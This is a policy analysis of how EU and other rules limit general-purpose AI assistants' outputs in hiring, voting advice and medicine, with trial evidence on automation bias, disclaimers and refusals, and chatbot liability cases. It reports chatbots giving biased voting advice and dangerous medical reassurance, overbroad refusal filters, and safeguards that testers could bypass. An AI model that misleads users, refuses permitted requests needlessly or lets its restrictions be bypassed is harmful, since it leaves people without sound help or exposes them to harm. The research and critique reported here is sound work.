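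DLA Piper argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The provider sets the purpose first, although a user can later change it under Article 25.

If users defined an assistant's purpose, a company could advertise it for every task and rarely be responsible for any high-risk use. Under paragraph 12, the company would be responsible unless it had properly excluded the use. DLA Piper acknowledges that the paragraph effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, but maintains that the draft mostly confirms that the burden falls on whoever directs a high-risk use.

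That conclusion seems too generous to the companies. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. If paragraph 12 makes an assistant high-risk from the start, a recruiter who ranks applicants with it has not changed its purpose, so the recruiter's firm is an ordinary deployer and the AI company remains the provider. DLA Piper's reading is right for companies that have consistently excluded the high-risk use, but not for those that market their assistants for everything.

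The wording of Article 25 may leave a loophole. A company could wrongly treat its assistant as low-risk and then argue that, because the system "has not been classified as high-risk", the recruiter's firm must take over the company's duties. It would be strange if the company's own mistake relieved it of those duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could rule out this argument.

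### A recruiter who asks for a ranking

Suppose a recruiter at a small building firm gives a general-purpose assistant twelve applications for a site manager's job and asks it to pick the best five. The request is the same in each row below, but who is responsible depends on how the AI company presents the assistant.

| How the AI company presents the assistant | Likely tier under the draft | Who has the provider's duties |
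|---|---|---|
| Advertises it for shortlisting applicants | High-risk | The AI company |
| Calls it useful for any task and doesn't exclude hiring | High-risk, under paragraph 12 | The AI company |
| Excludes hiring clearly in all its materials | Not high-risk as sold | Possibly the building firm, under Article 25 |

In the last row, the building firm would have to document the system, check its data for bias and declare its accuracy, although it has never seen the training data and can't inspect the model. The AI company could do far more of this, but because it carefully ruled out high-risk uses, it has avoided these duties and wouldn't have to help the firm.

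It is also unclear whether a single request is enough to change a system's purpose. An agency that writes permanent instructions for ranking applicants and gives all its staff access has clearly set up a hiring tool. A recruiter who asks an assistant just once to rank applicants has done something closer to breaking the terms of service. Treating the recruiter's employer as a provider would be disproportionate, but ignoring the request would leave twelve applicants without the protection the Act intends for them.

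Reading all twelve applications as well wouldn't change the risk tier. The European Commission's example of a high-risk hiring tool produces a "top 5" that recruiters can override. The tool still counts as high-risk because its ranking appreciably influences the decision.

This creates a difficulty for usage policies that allow AI in hiring under certain conditions. Anthropic, for example, lets customers use Claude to screen job applicants if a qualified person reviews its recommendations. The condition makes the use safer but doesn't exclude hiring, so under paragraph 12 a policy like this could count as evidence that the provider intends the use. A company that writes sensible rules for hiring might therefore be worse off than one that bans it but does nothing to enforce the ban, which is another reason to look at what the software does.

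### A voter who asks for advice

Voting advice is a harder case because the user is usually a private person, who is not a deployer under the Act. With no employer or agency between the AI company and the voter, any duties would fall on the company.

Annex III of the Act covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, provided that people are directly exposed to the output. The European Commission includes the choice of whether to vote at all. It gives two examples that resemble a general-purpose assistant:

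- a party's chatbot that talks to voters to persuade them to support a candidate
- a voting aid that uses AI to compare a person's views with the parties' positions and recommend the closest match.

Both are high-risk but legal. The Commission describes political influence as a legitimate activity and leaves illegal interference to other laws. A party's chatbot may urge people to vote for the party once its provider and deployer meet their duties. A traditional voting aid that scores a fixed questionnaire by fixed rules is not an AI system under the Act, so none of these duties apply to it.

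The draft is less clear about an assistant that gives voting advice only because someone asks. It requires that a system be directed at electoral influence and not "merely be incidentally capable of it", so a social media feed that happens to recommend political posts is not high-risk. But it also exempts general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, which implies that those without them could be high-risk. Paragraph 12 supports this stricter reading for assistants that companies market for every purpose.

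Shortly before the national election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested how well chatbots advise voters. It gave the views of invented voters to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and one from the French company Mistral) and compared their advice with that of two established Dutch voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. Some other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the invented voter's views matched theirs.

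Errors like these are worse than random ones, because random errors in favour of different parties would partly cancel out. A consistent bias towards two parties adds up across voters, and no individual voter can see it because each gets only one plausible answer. The authority urged voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked the companies to prevent this use.

The test used invented voters, so it can't show how many real people asked for advice or followed it. The chatbots are also more than a year old, and current models may match views to parties better or decline more often. But the test shows why intention is a poor guide to risk here. None of the four chatbots was a dedicated voting aid, yet a voter who followed their advice could be misled as badly as by a faulty voting aid. The high-risk duties would require the maker of an AI voting aid to test its accuracy, while a general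 assistant might not be covered because its influence was incidental.

Refusing to recommend a party also leaves some difficult cases. "Which parties want to lower the pension age?" is a request for facts, and a neutral list should be allowed. But the list amounts to advice if only one party wants to lower it and the voter has just said that nothing else matters to them.

### Four remedies and their costs

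A company that can't know the use in advance has four main options.

| Remedy | Privacy | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the use from the conversation | Software checks what every user writes | Most users keep full answers | Users can hide the use, and harmless requests can look risky |
| Verify users | Users give up anonymity | People without the right documents or employer lose out | Shows who is asking, but not why |
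| Build separate products | Needs little extra data | Specialised products may cost more | The company can test each product for its task |
| Apply the strictest limit to everyone | Needs no data about the user | Everyone loses the output, including for harmless uses | Doesn't depend on guessing the user's purpose |

Software can infer the use most reliably when people have no reason to hide it. A recruiter who doesn't know the rules will probably mention the vacancy, the interviews and the salary, but one who knows them can remove the names, call the applicants "profiles" and score each one in a separate chat. The software will also stop some jobseekers who only want help with their own CVs. When the risky use is rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the correct ones.

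The privacy risk depends on what the company keeps. Checking a message for a request to rank applicants reveals little beyond what the assistant already has to process. A stored label showing that someone asked for voting advice is more sensitive, because EU data protection law gives political opinions special protection. A company could reduce this risk by deleting the label after using it for one answer.

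Verifying who users are works better for questions about dangerous viruses than for everyday advice. Knowing who a voter is doesn't help the company, since every adult citizen has a legitimate reason to ask political questions, and linking names to those questions would create a new danger. A request to rank people is more likely to be for a real hiring decision if it comes from an employer's account, but the employee who sends it may also use that account to improve their own CV.

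Separate products fit the AI Act most naturally. A company could sell a hiring product that meets the high-risk duties and keep its general assistant out of hiring, even if both run on the same model. It could test the hiring product on real job adverts and look for bias against women or disabled applicants. But the building firm's recruiter won't pay for the hiring product if the general assistant produces the same ranking for free, so the general assistant still needs a limit.

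Applying the strictest limit to everyone takes little away from users when the restricted output is narrow and people have a good alternative. Voting advice in the Netherlands meets both conditions. An assistant there can explain what the parties propose and direct voters to an established voting aid without knowing anything about them. People who want to talk through their choice do lose something, and users would lose more in a country without good voting aids.

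A flat limit would do more damage in hiring if it covered every comparison of CVs, because jobseekers, careers teachers and researchers would lose a useful tool. The company could instead limit only the ranking of different people for a real vacancy. The assistant would then look mainly at what it was about to produce, which is easier to recognise than the user's motive. It would still make mistakes when a teacher's invented applicants looked real.

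No single remedy suits every use. For voting advice, the flat limit is probably best, because verification would expose people's politics and the Dutch test found serious errors. For hiring, a separate product combined with a limit on ranking in the general assistant seems better, since paying for a specialised tool would burden employers less than a bad ranking would harm applicants. Inferring the user's purpose is most useful where a flat limit would withhold too much, such as on questions about health or debt, but the company should then treat the inference as uncertain.

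## What warnings, human review and withheld advice do to outcomes

When an assistant declines to rank job applicants or recommend a political party, its users lose help. That loss is justified only if lighter measures would protect people less well. Many existing rules use lighter measures, such as human decision-makers (Canada), review by qualified people (Anthropic) and notices to chatbot users (Utah). Experiments can show how much these measures achieve and, to some extent, what people lose when advice is withheld.

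Most of the useful evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers. There is less evidence on decisions about benefits, loans and jobs, which often have no agreed right answer.

### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. It can lead a reviewer to give up a correct judgment because the machine's answer differs, or to accept that answer without checking it for mistakes. The habit is understandable, since checking takes effort and a good system is usually right. It may also get worse as systems improve, because a reviewer who sees one error in 200 cases gets little practice at spotting errors.

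*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

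Physicians given sound advice in all six cases averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because both groups had sound advice in the other three cases, the gap in the flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no group without AI, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Some of it may come from physicians who ignored a bad recommendation but would have needed a good one to solve the case. The trial therefore shows that physicians missed many of the errors, but not that they would have done better without AI. It still casts doubt on rules that rely on the reviewer's vigilance, such as the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, because these physicians missed errors despite 20 hours of recent training.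 Untrained physicians might have missed more.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made estimates from tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. A judgment counted as correct if it put the value on the right side of 25%. Wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small for firm statistical tests.

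Bad AI advice can still mislead reviewers even when the system gives them an explanation to check. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews the medical trials, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### The reviewer compared with the machine

Reviewers can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both mistakes. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether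 the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

| Who answers | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |

The last row comes from the study's counts of cases in which CORA and a physician disagreed. CORA helped the physicians, who corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But they would have scored even higher by accepting all of CORA's answers. Their review removed 31 of CORA's 92 mistakes but added 67 of their own, mostly because they kept a wrong answer when CORA had the right one.

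So the review let about two thirds of the wrong outputs through, and on balance it lowered accuracy. Language models are very good at exam-style questions like the ones used here. A dermatologist in a clinic can also touch the skin and ask the patient how long the rash has been there, so review may help more in practice. But other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

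The sources CORA cited seemed to help physicians reject some of its wrong answers and accept others. When CORA was wrong and the physician saw no support for its answer in the sources, the physician kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When the physician thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, this fell to 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support in them. Even so, requiring AI advice to cite its sources could make the remaining errors more convincing.

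### When review helped

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI system in which human review worked much better. Across 5,264 readings with AI assistance, pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 and gave up a correct one in 32. The AI was wrong 120 times, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

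The difference probably comes partly from what the reviewers could see. A pathologist looks at the same tissue as the AI and can judge it independently. Similarly, the staff who check possible driving offences in Queensland have the photograph. An official who receives only a fraud score for a benefit claim has much less to check it against.

Telling reviewers which advice to check closely also helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average accuracy rating that three other language models gave the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points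 higher than the other half, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This result supports automated checks at least as much as human ones, because other models found the doubtful cases. Those models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, since models with similar training could make the same natural errors.

Studies of hiring, lending and welfare suggest that the same problems occur outside medicine. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) examined human oversight in lending and hiring scenarios for the European Commission. A conference paper by Gaudeul reports that a discriminatory AI system swayed the people overseeing it towards discrimination. The paper also reports algorithm aversion, which leads overseers to reject a fair system's recommendations. In these settings, a biased recommendation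 can do harm even if a person makes every final decision.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on food assistance in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. That is encouraging for tools that look up rules, but it gives little evidence of how caseworkers decide whether to overrule a recommended refusal. A researcher behind a 2026 experiment on AI-assisted marking told Monash University, in *AI blind spot* (2026), that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

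### How a correct answer gets lost

Members of the public usually have no one to review an AI's answers. They also have to describe the problem themselves, which matters as much as the quality of the model. The main evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK by Bean, Payne and colleagues.

Each participant received a medical scenario, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache during a night at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

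Given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used the same models did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The gap was much larger for identifying the medical conditions.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 90.8% to 99.2%, depending on the model |
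| The model talks with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people who had a model.

The conversations explain some of the loss. The researchers read 30 of them, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. A doctor would have asked for it, but the models often didn't. The models also mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and left the participant to choose. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had chosen at random.

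Some of the model's advice was also wrong. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results complicate the scale from information to action because they cast doubt on the assumption that information is safe and only recommendations need a limit. The models were very good at naming conditions from a full description, but people still failed to turn what they read into a good decision. A list of possibilities leaves the hardest part, making the decision, to the user. A rule that turned every recommendation into a list could therefore make some decisions worse.

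Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. More recent studies have mostly tested models without such users. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 found the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of emergency cases at an early stage. *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (HealthDay, 2026) summarises a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible causes to consider. Someone at home with a new symptom usually needs help with that list, because they haven't yet had the tests that would settle the diagnosis.

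### What a warning adds

Disclaimers cost a company almost nothing and users still get their answers, so if they worked, they would often be better than limits.

Models seem to give disclaimers less often than they used to, according to recent studies cited in *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, although that paper's own researchers often saw medical disclaimers. The rate depends heavily on the question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 207 of 250 answers to written questions, but in only 14 of 50 answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert gave none with images, though each answered only five such questions.

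In at least one test, older models gave more warnings when answering questions about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested three of them on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, and GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. The two studies used different prompts, so they don't prove that disclaimers have become less common. But a person who uploads a photograph of a mole can't count on a warning, even though software that analyses medical images normally falls under device law.

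A warning is most useful when it appears with dangerous answers and not with others. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. Across these cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that contained a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship to the share that were potentially harmful, so a patient would have learned almost nothing about an answer's danger from whether it had a disclaimer.

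Referrals seem to match the level of risk more closely. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, the models almost always responded to highly urgent questions with an explicit or urgent referral. "Go to the emergency department now" is more useful than "I am not a doctor", but it is also a recommendation, so a strict ban on medical advice may forbid the best warnings.

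The evidence on whether disclaimers change what people do is mixed. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites earlier work suggesting that disclaimers alone may have little effect on perception and behaviour, but also a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Both could be right, since a spoken warning about a particular symptom is harder to ignore than a line of grey text under every answer. The traffic lights in the trial with 72 physicians fit this explanation because they changed from case to case, but patients may not respond to them as doctors did.

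### What people lose when advice is missing

The control group in the study by Bean and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what the public would lose if chatbots withheld medical advice. People in this group had no assigned chatbot, and they chose the right course of action as often as people who had one. For the models of 2024 and these ten scenarios, withholding the chatbot's help would not have left the average user worse off. Some individuals would still have lost a good answer, and the participants were healthy people with access to a search engine.

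Withholding medical advice from AI systems may do more harm now. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case as a doctor would. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise their ideas as results arrive. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

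| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). If a rule stopped a system like this from giving its diagnosis to a generalist who could not diagnose a patient, the patient could wait months for a diagnosis the system had already produced.

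The results are much weaker evidence about a person who asks for advice at home. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and answers questions. If the system orders a test missing from the original case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. One case involves a hospital patient who has drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary model identified an antibiotic as a possible cause and ordered a brain scan. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it, which a real patient might have denied.

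When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share who named a relevant condition rose from under 34.5% to 60.7%, and the simulated scores hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. MAI-DxO may avoid part of this problem because it asks for the information it needs, which the models in that study often failed to do. But it also relies on tests, such as blood tests, that someone at home can't get just by answering questions. In the 2025 version, the standard system ordered tests worth $4,735 per case.

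The hard cases also contained no healthy people, so that version could not measure false alarms. A system that always suspects a rare disease might do well on such cases but frighten thousands of people who have ordinary headaches. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday medicine, but they are still simulations. The physicians in the earlier version were generalists, who would normally send patients like those in the hard cases to a specialist. EconoTimes notes that the 2026 comparison did not include specialist teams either.

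The study also did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a trial at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess the same patients independently. That trial should show whether real patients give the system enough information for a diagnosis. Until then, the evidence for offering such a system to doctors is far stronger than the evidence for letting patients act on its diagnosis alone.

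Needless refusals are another drawback, and Anthropic's first biology filter, which was too broad, suggests that they can be common. But the company's figures count interruptions, so they don't show how many people were worse off.

Refusals can also be arbitrary. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* tested four chatbots by asking them for remedies, and found that refusals clustered by chatbot and by date. It concluded that software changes explained the refusals better than the patients' medical complaints did. It also found that the restrictions could often be bypassed. Refusing to suggest a homeopathic remedy does little harm, but the same pattern would be a serious problem for advice about medicines. A patient could get an answer one day and a refusal another, and learn only to keep asking until the chatbot answers.

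How much harm a refusal does probably depends mostly on what the person does next. The British control group mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, but the researchers had assigned them to do without a chatbot. Someone who has just been refused may rephrase the question, try another assistant, phone a pharmacist or give up. These responses have very different consequences, and counts of refusals don't distinguish between them.

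### Which limits the evidence supports

Banning AI recommendations looks like a mistake when the users are professionals who can examine the evidence themselves. In the CORA experiment, withholding the system's answers would have prevented 23 harmful changes of mind and 110 helpful ones. The physicians answered each question twice, so a few of the helpful changes may have come from reconsidering the question rather than from the system's answer. It makes more sense to have professionals record their own view first and to flag doubtful recommendations.

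A selective limit might do better than a ban or free access. Three physicians rated CORA's sources on 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 questions where a majority of them saw support for its answer, and on 25 of the 38 where they did not. A rule that withheld the unsupported answers would have removed 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers, but also 25 right ones. By the threshold formula, the rule is worthwhile once a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good, which must be true of many medical decisions. However, the 11 wrong answers that remained would be the most persuasive, and a product would need software that judged the sources as well as the physicians did.

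There is only weak evidence that the Canadian rule requiring a person to make high-impact decisions improves accuracy. Reviewers miss many of a system's errors and add some of their own. The better arguments for the rule are that it keeps someone answerable for the decision and lets the person affected put their case to a human. A government that mainly wants fewer mistakes should show its officials the underlying file and occasionally test them with planted errors.

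For the public, the strongest case is for limiting reassurance. Participants in the British study tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a model, and the worst advice the researchers quote told someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down. An assistant could still explain symptoms and tell people to seek help, but it would have to ask the questions a doctor would ask before telling anyone that it is safe to wait. This would send some healthy people to busy clinics, but a wasted appointment usually does less harm than an untreated haemorrhage.

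A general disclaimer can't replace that limit. Little here supports a ban on all medical information, which would also remove the answers that models give best and the referrals that might save someone's life.

These conclusions are tentative because neither the British study nor the CORA experiment made the most relevant comparison, between an assistant that gives full answers and the same assistant with a limit. The British study compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't, and the CORA experiment did much the same with physicians. A researcher could test the effect of limits by randomly assigning users to a version that recommends, one that only informs or one that refers them to a person, and then recording what they decide.

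It would be safest to start with written scenarios, so that no one with a real emergency ends up in the wrong group. A pharmacy could then run the trial on questions about mild, common ailments, where any of the three replies is acceptable. It would need to follow up with the customers who got no recommendation and count how many spoke to the pharmacist, asked another chatbot or guessed.

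## What follows where no rule limits the output

The evidence supports a few narrow limits, such as one on telling people it is safe to wait, but existing rules rarely impose them. Some of these gaps matter little because another law covers them. Others leave people with no remedy until after they are harmed, and sometimes with none at all.

### Five outputs, four kinds of rule

| Output | EU AI Act | Australian state frameworks (public agencies only) | Professional rules | Company policies |
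|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of benefit rules | Leaves it alone, apart from a notice and a mark | Set conditions: assessment, and review of riskier projects | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| Statement that a person probably qualifies | Sets conditions from December 2027 if an agency uses the system to assess claims | Set the same conditions | Mostly leave it alone | Set conditions for some organisations, but not for a user at home |
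| Automated refusal of the benefit | Sets conditions from December 2027 | Set conditions, and Queensland forbids it for systems that depend on human oversight | Leave it alone | Forbid it without human review, under standard terms |
| Personal medication dose | Sets conditions from August 2028 if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Set conditions | Set conditions for software made for the purpose, but often not for general assistants | Set conditions for businesses, but not for a user at home |
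| Sexualised image of a real person | Forbids tools that make explicit images without consent, if they exist for this or lack reasonable safeguards | Set conditions, but the assessments have no specific ban | Leave it alone | Vary, as the Grok scandal showed |

The AI Act forbids only one of these five outputs, the image. The strictest general rules listed in the table for the automated refusal are private companies' standard terms. Article 22 of the GDPR and Canada's directive also restrict such refusals, so the gap is smaller in the EU and Canada than it appears in the table.

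People at home are least protected when they ask a general assistant whether they qualify for a benefit or how much of a medicine to take. No agency is involved, the assistant usually isn't a medical device, and usage policies mostly regulate businesses.

### A contract in place of a law

Where the law sets no limit, a company's policy is the rule that applies in practice. An agency that wants a chatbot to refuse claims on its own, for example, is bound by its contract with the AI company.

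This protection is limited because the agency can negotiate different terms or switch to a downloadable model. A claimant who loses a benefit because the agency broke Anthropic's policy normally can't sue for the breach, since claimants are usually not parties to the contract. Anthropic could close the agency's account, but that wouldn't restore the benefit.

### One question, two channels

The same advice can also be limited in one channel but not in another. A pharmacy that builds its chatbot on Claude needs a qualified person to review a personal recommendation about painkillers, but the customer can ask a general assistant the same question without that review.

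Whether the pharmacy's limit helps depends on where its customers go next. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot would get 2% of these questions wrong and the general assistant 5%. If the chatbot declines to answer and more than 40% of its customers turn to the general assistant, the limit increases wrong advice. If nearly all of them ask the pharmacist instead, the limit prevents most of the wrong advice. These figures are invented, but a regulator would need the real ones to know whether limiting one channel reduces harm or just moves it to another.

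Different limits make sense when the channel changes what someone can do with the answer, as with doctors and patients, but less so when the same person gets the same answer and only the product's stated purpose differs.

### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake

When no rule limits the output in advance, much of the responsibility falls on deployers and users, and on courts after something goes wrong. The best-known case is Moffatt v Air Canada. Jake Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The airline's chatbot said Moffatt could claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days, according to Information Age, but Air Canada's policy required passengers to apply before booking.

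In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour advice given by its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions". GZERO Media reports that the tribunal saw no difference between information from "a static page or a chatbot".

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result on May 12, 2026. When someone asked the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, whether the company's two well-known doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. A consumer association sued under Germany's general law against misleading business practices.

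Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that the texts it drew on were accurate, and that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court accepted none of these arguments. It treated the chatbot as a tool under the company's control. Its main evidence was that, after the complaint, Aesthetify had added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court reasoned that the company could have done so before launch. It also thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

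The ruling was not final as of June 2026, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). If it stands, it will show that a general law that never mentions AI can limit a chatbot's output. The court ordered the company to stop making three specific claims about its doctors or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It based its decision partly on the especially strict standards businesses must meet in health care because mistakes there have serious consequences.

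DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend towards making companies strictly liable for chatbot statements on their own websites. It also discusses a 2025 California law, AB 316, that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it.

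Other German rulings protect people a chatbot describes. A Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable for a false public statement that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries.

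None of these rulings settles whether a company is liable when its general assistant gives someone bad personal advice. Air Canada and Aesthetify were responsible for accurate information about their own fares and doctors, which a court could easily check. The maker of a general assistant has no such connection to a user's benefit claim. The Hamm court also left open whether a company is liable for a false answer that the user provoked with a leading question, and people often ask leading questions about their own health.

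### EU product liability and lost money

The EU's new product liability rules come closer to covering personal advice, at least when it causes an injury. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by contract, and a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

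The rules cover products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This could matter a great deal for assistants, which companies update often. About four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

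The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. A wrong medication dose that causes internal bleeding could lead to a claim, but a wrong answer about a benefit could not, because the claimant loses only money. A sexualised image could qualify only if it caused a covered harm, such as a recognised psychological illness, since the directive excludes claims based on privacy alone. The directive also does not cover financial losses from AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves the client to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

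Even for injuries, AI companies have a possible defence. The directive does not treat information as a product, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the 2021 Krone case that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. AI companies might argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*.

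The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes when a platform should be liable for errors in what its AI shows users, using the example of a horseradish poultice that should stay on the skin for eight minutes. If a user mistakenly posts the recipe with "eight hours" and the platform's AI merely displays the post, the platform should have the same protection as a newspaper. The platform should be liable if its AI writes the recipe itself and gets the time wrong, or if faulty training makes the AI select the one wrong post over several correct ones.

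This distinction seems right because the company controls what its software generates but not what strangers write. Liability would cover most chatbot answers. The person with the burned skin may not notice any difference, though. A cautious company might also start quoting websites instead of writing its own answers. The proposal isn't binding, and the Court of Justice may adopt a different distinction.

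An injured user must also show that the defect caused the injury. That is hard when the user chose to follow the advice, and national laws differ on how to treat such choices. The directive helps by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. In especially difficult cases, it also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link that the user has shown to be likely.

A mistake doesn't always prove that a product is defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the European Law Institute points out that this doesn't mean absolute safety. A court may therefore have to decide how many wrong doses are acceptable.

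### Harm from a system that meets every duty

The AI Act doesn't limit how many wrong decisions a high-risk system may make. Suppose an agency's chatbot decides 200,000 benefit claims a year, and the agency sets a target of 97% accuracy under Article 9. If the chatbot just meets that target, it gets 6,000 claims wrong each year, and the agency can still meet all its process duties under the Act.

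The duties still offer some protection, because logs make a pattern of bad refusals easier to find and the agency can't lawfully ignore a risk to fundamental rights once it notices one. They do much less for people whom a chatbot wrongly discourages from applying.

A company can still be liable for a product that meets every specific legal requirement. Under the product liability directive, a product can be defective because it is less safe than the public may expect. That protects users, but it means a careful company can't be sure in advance what error rate a court will accept.

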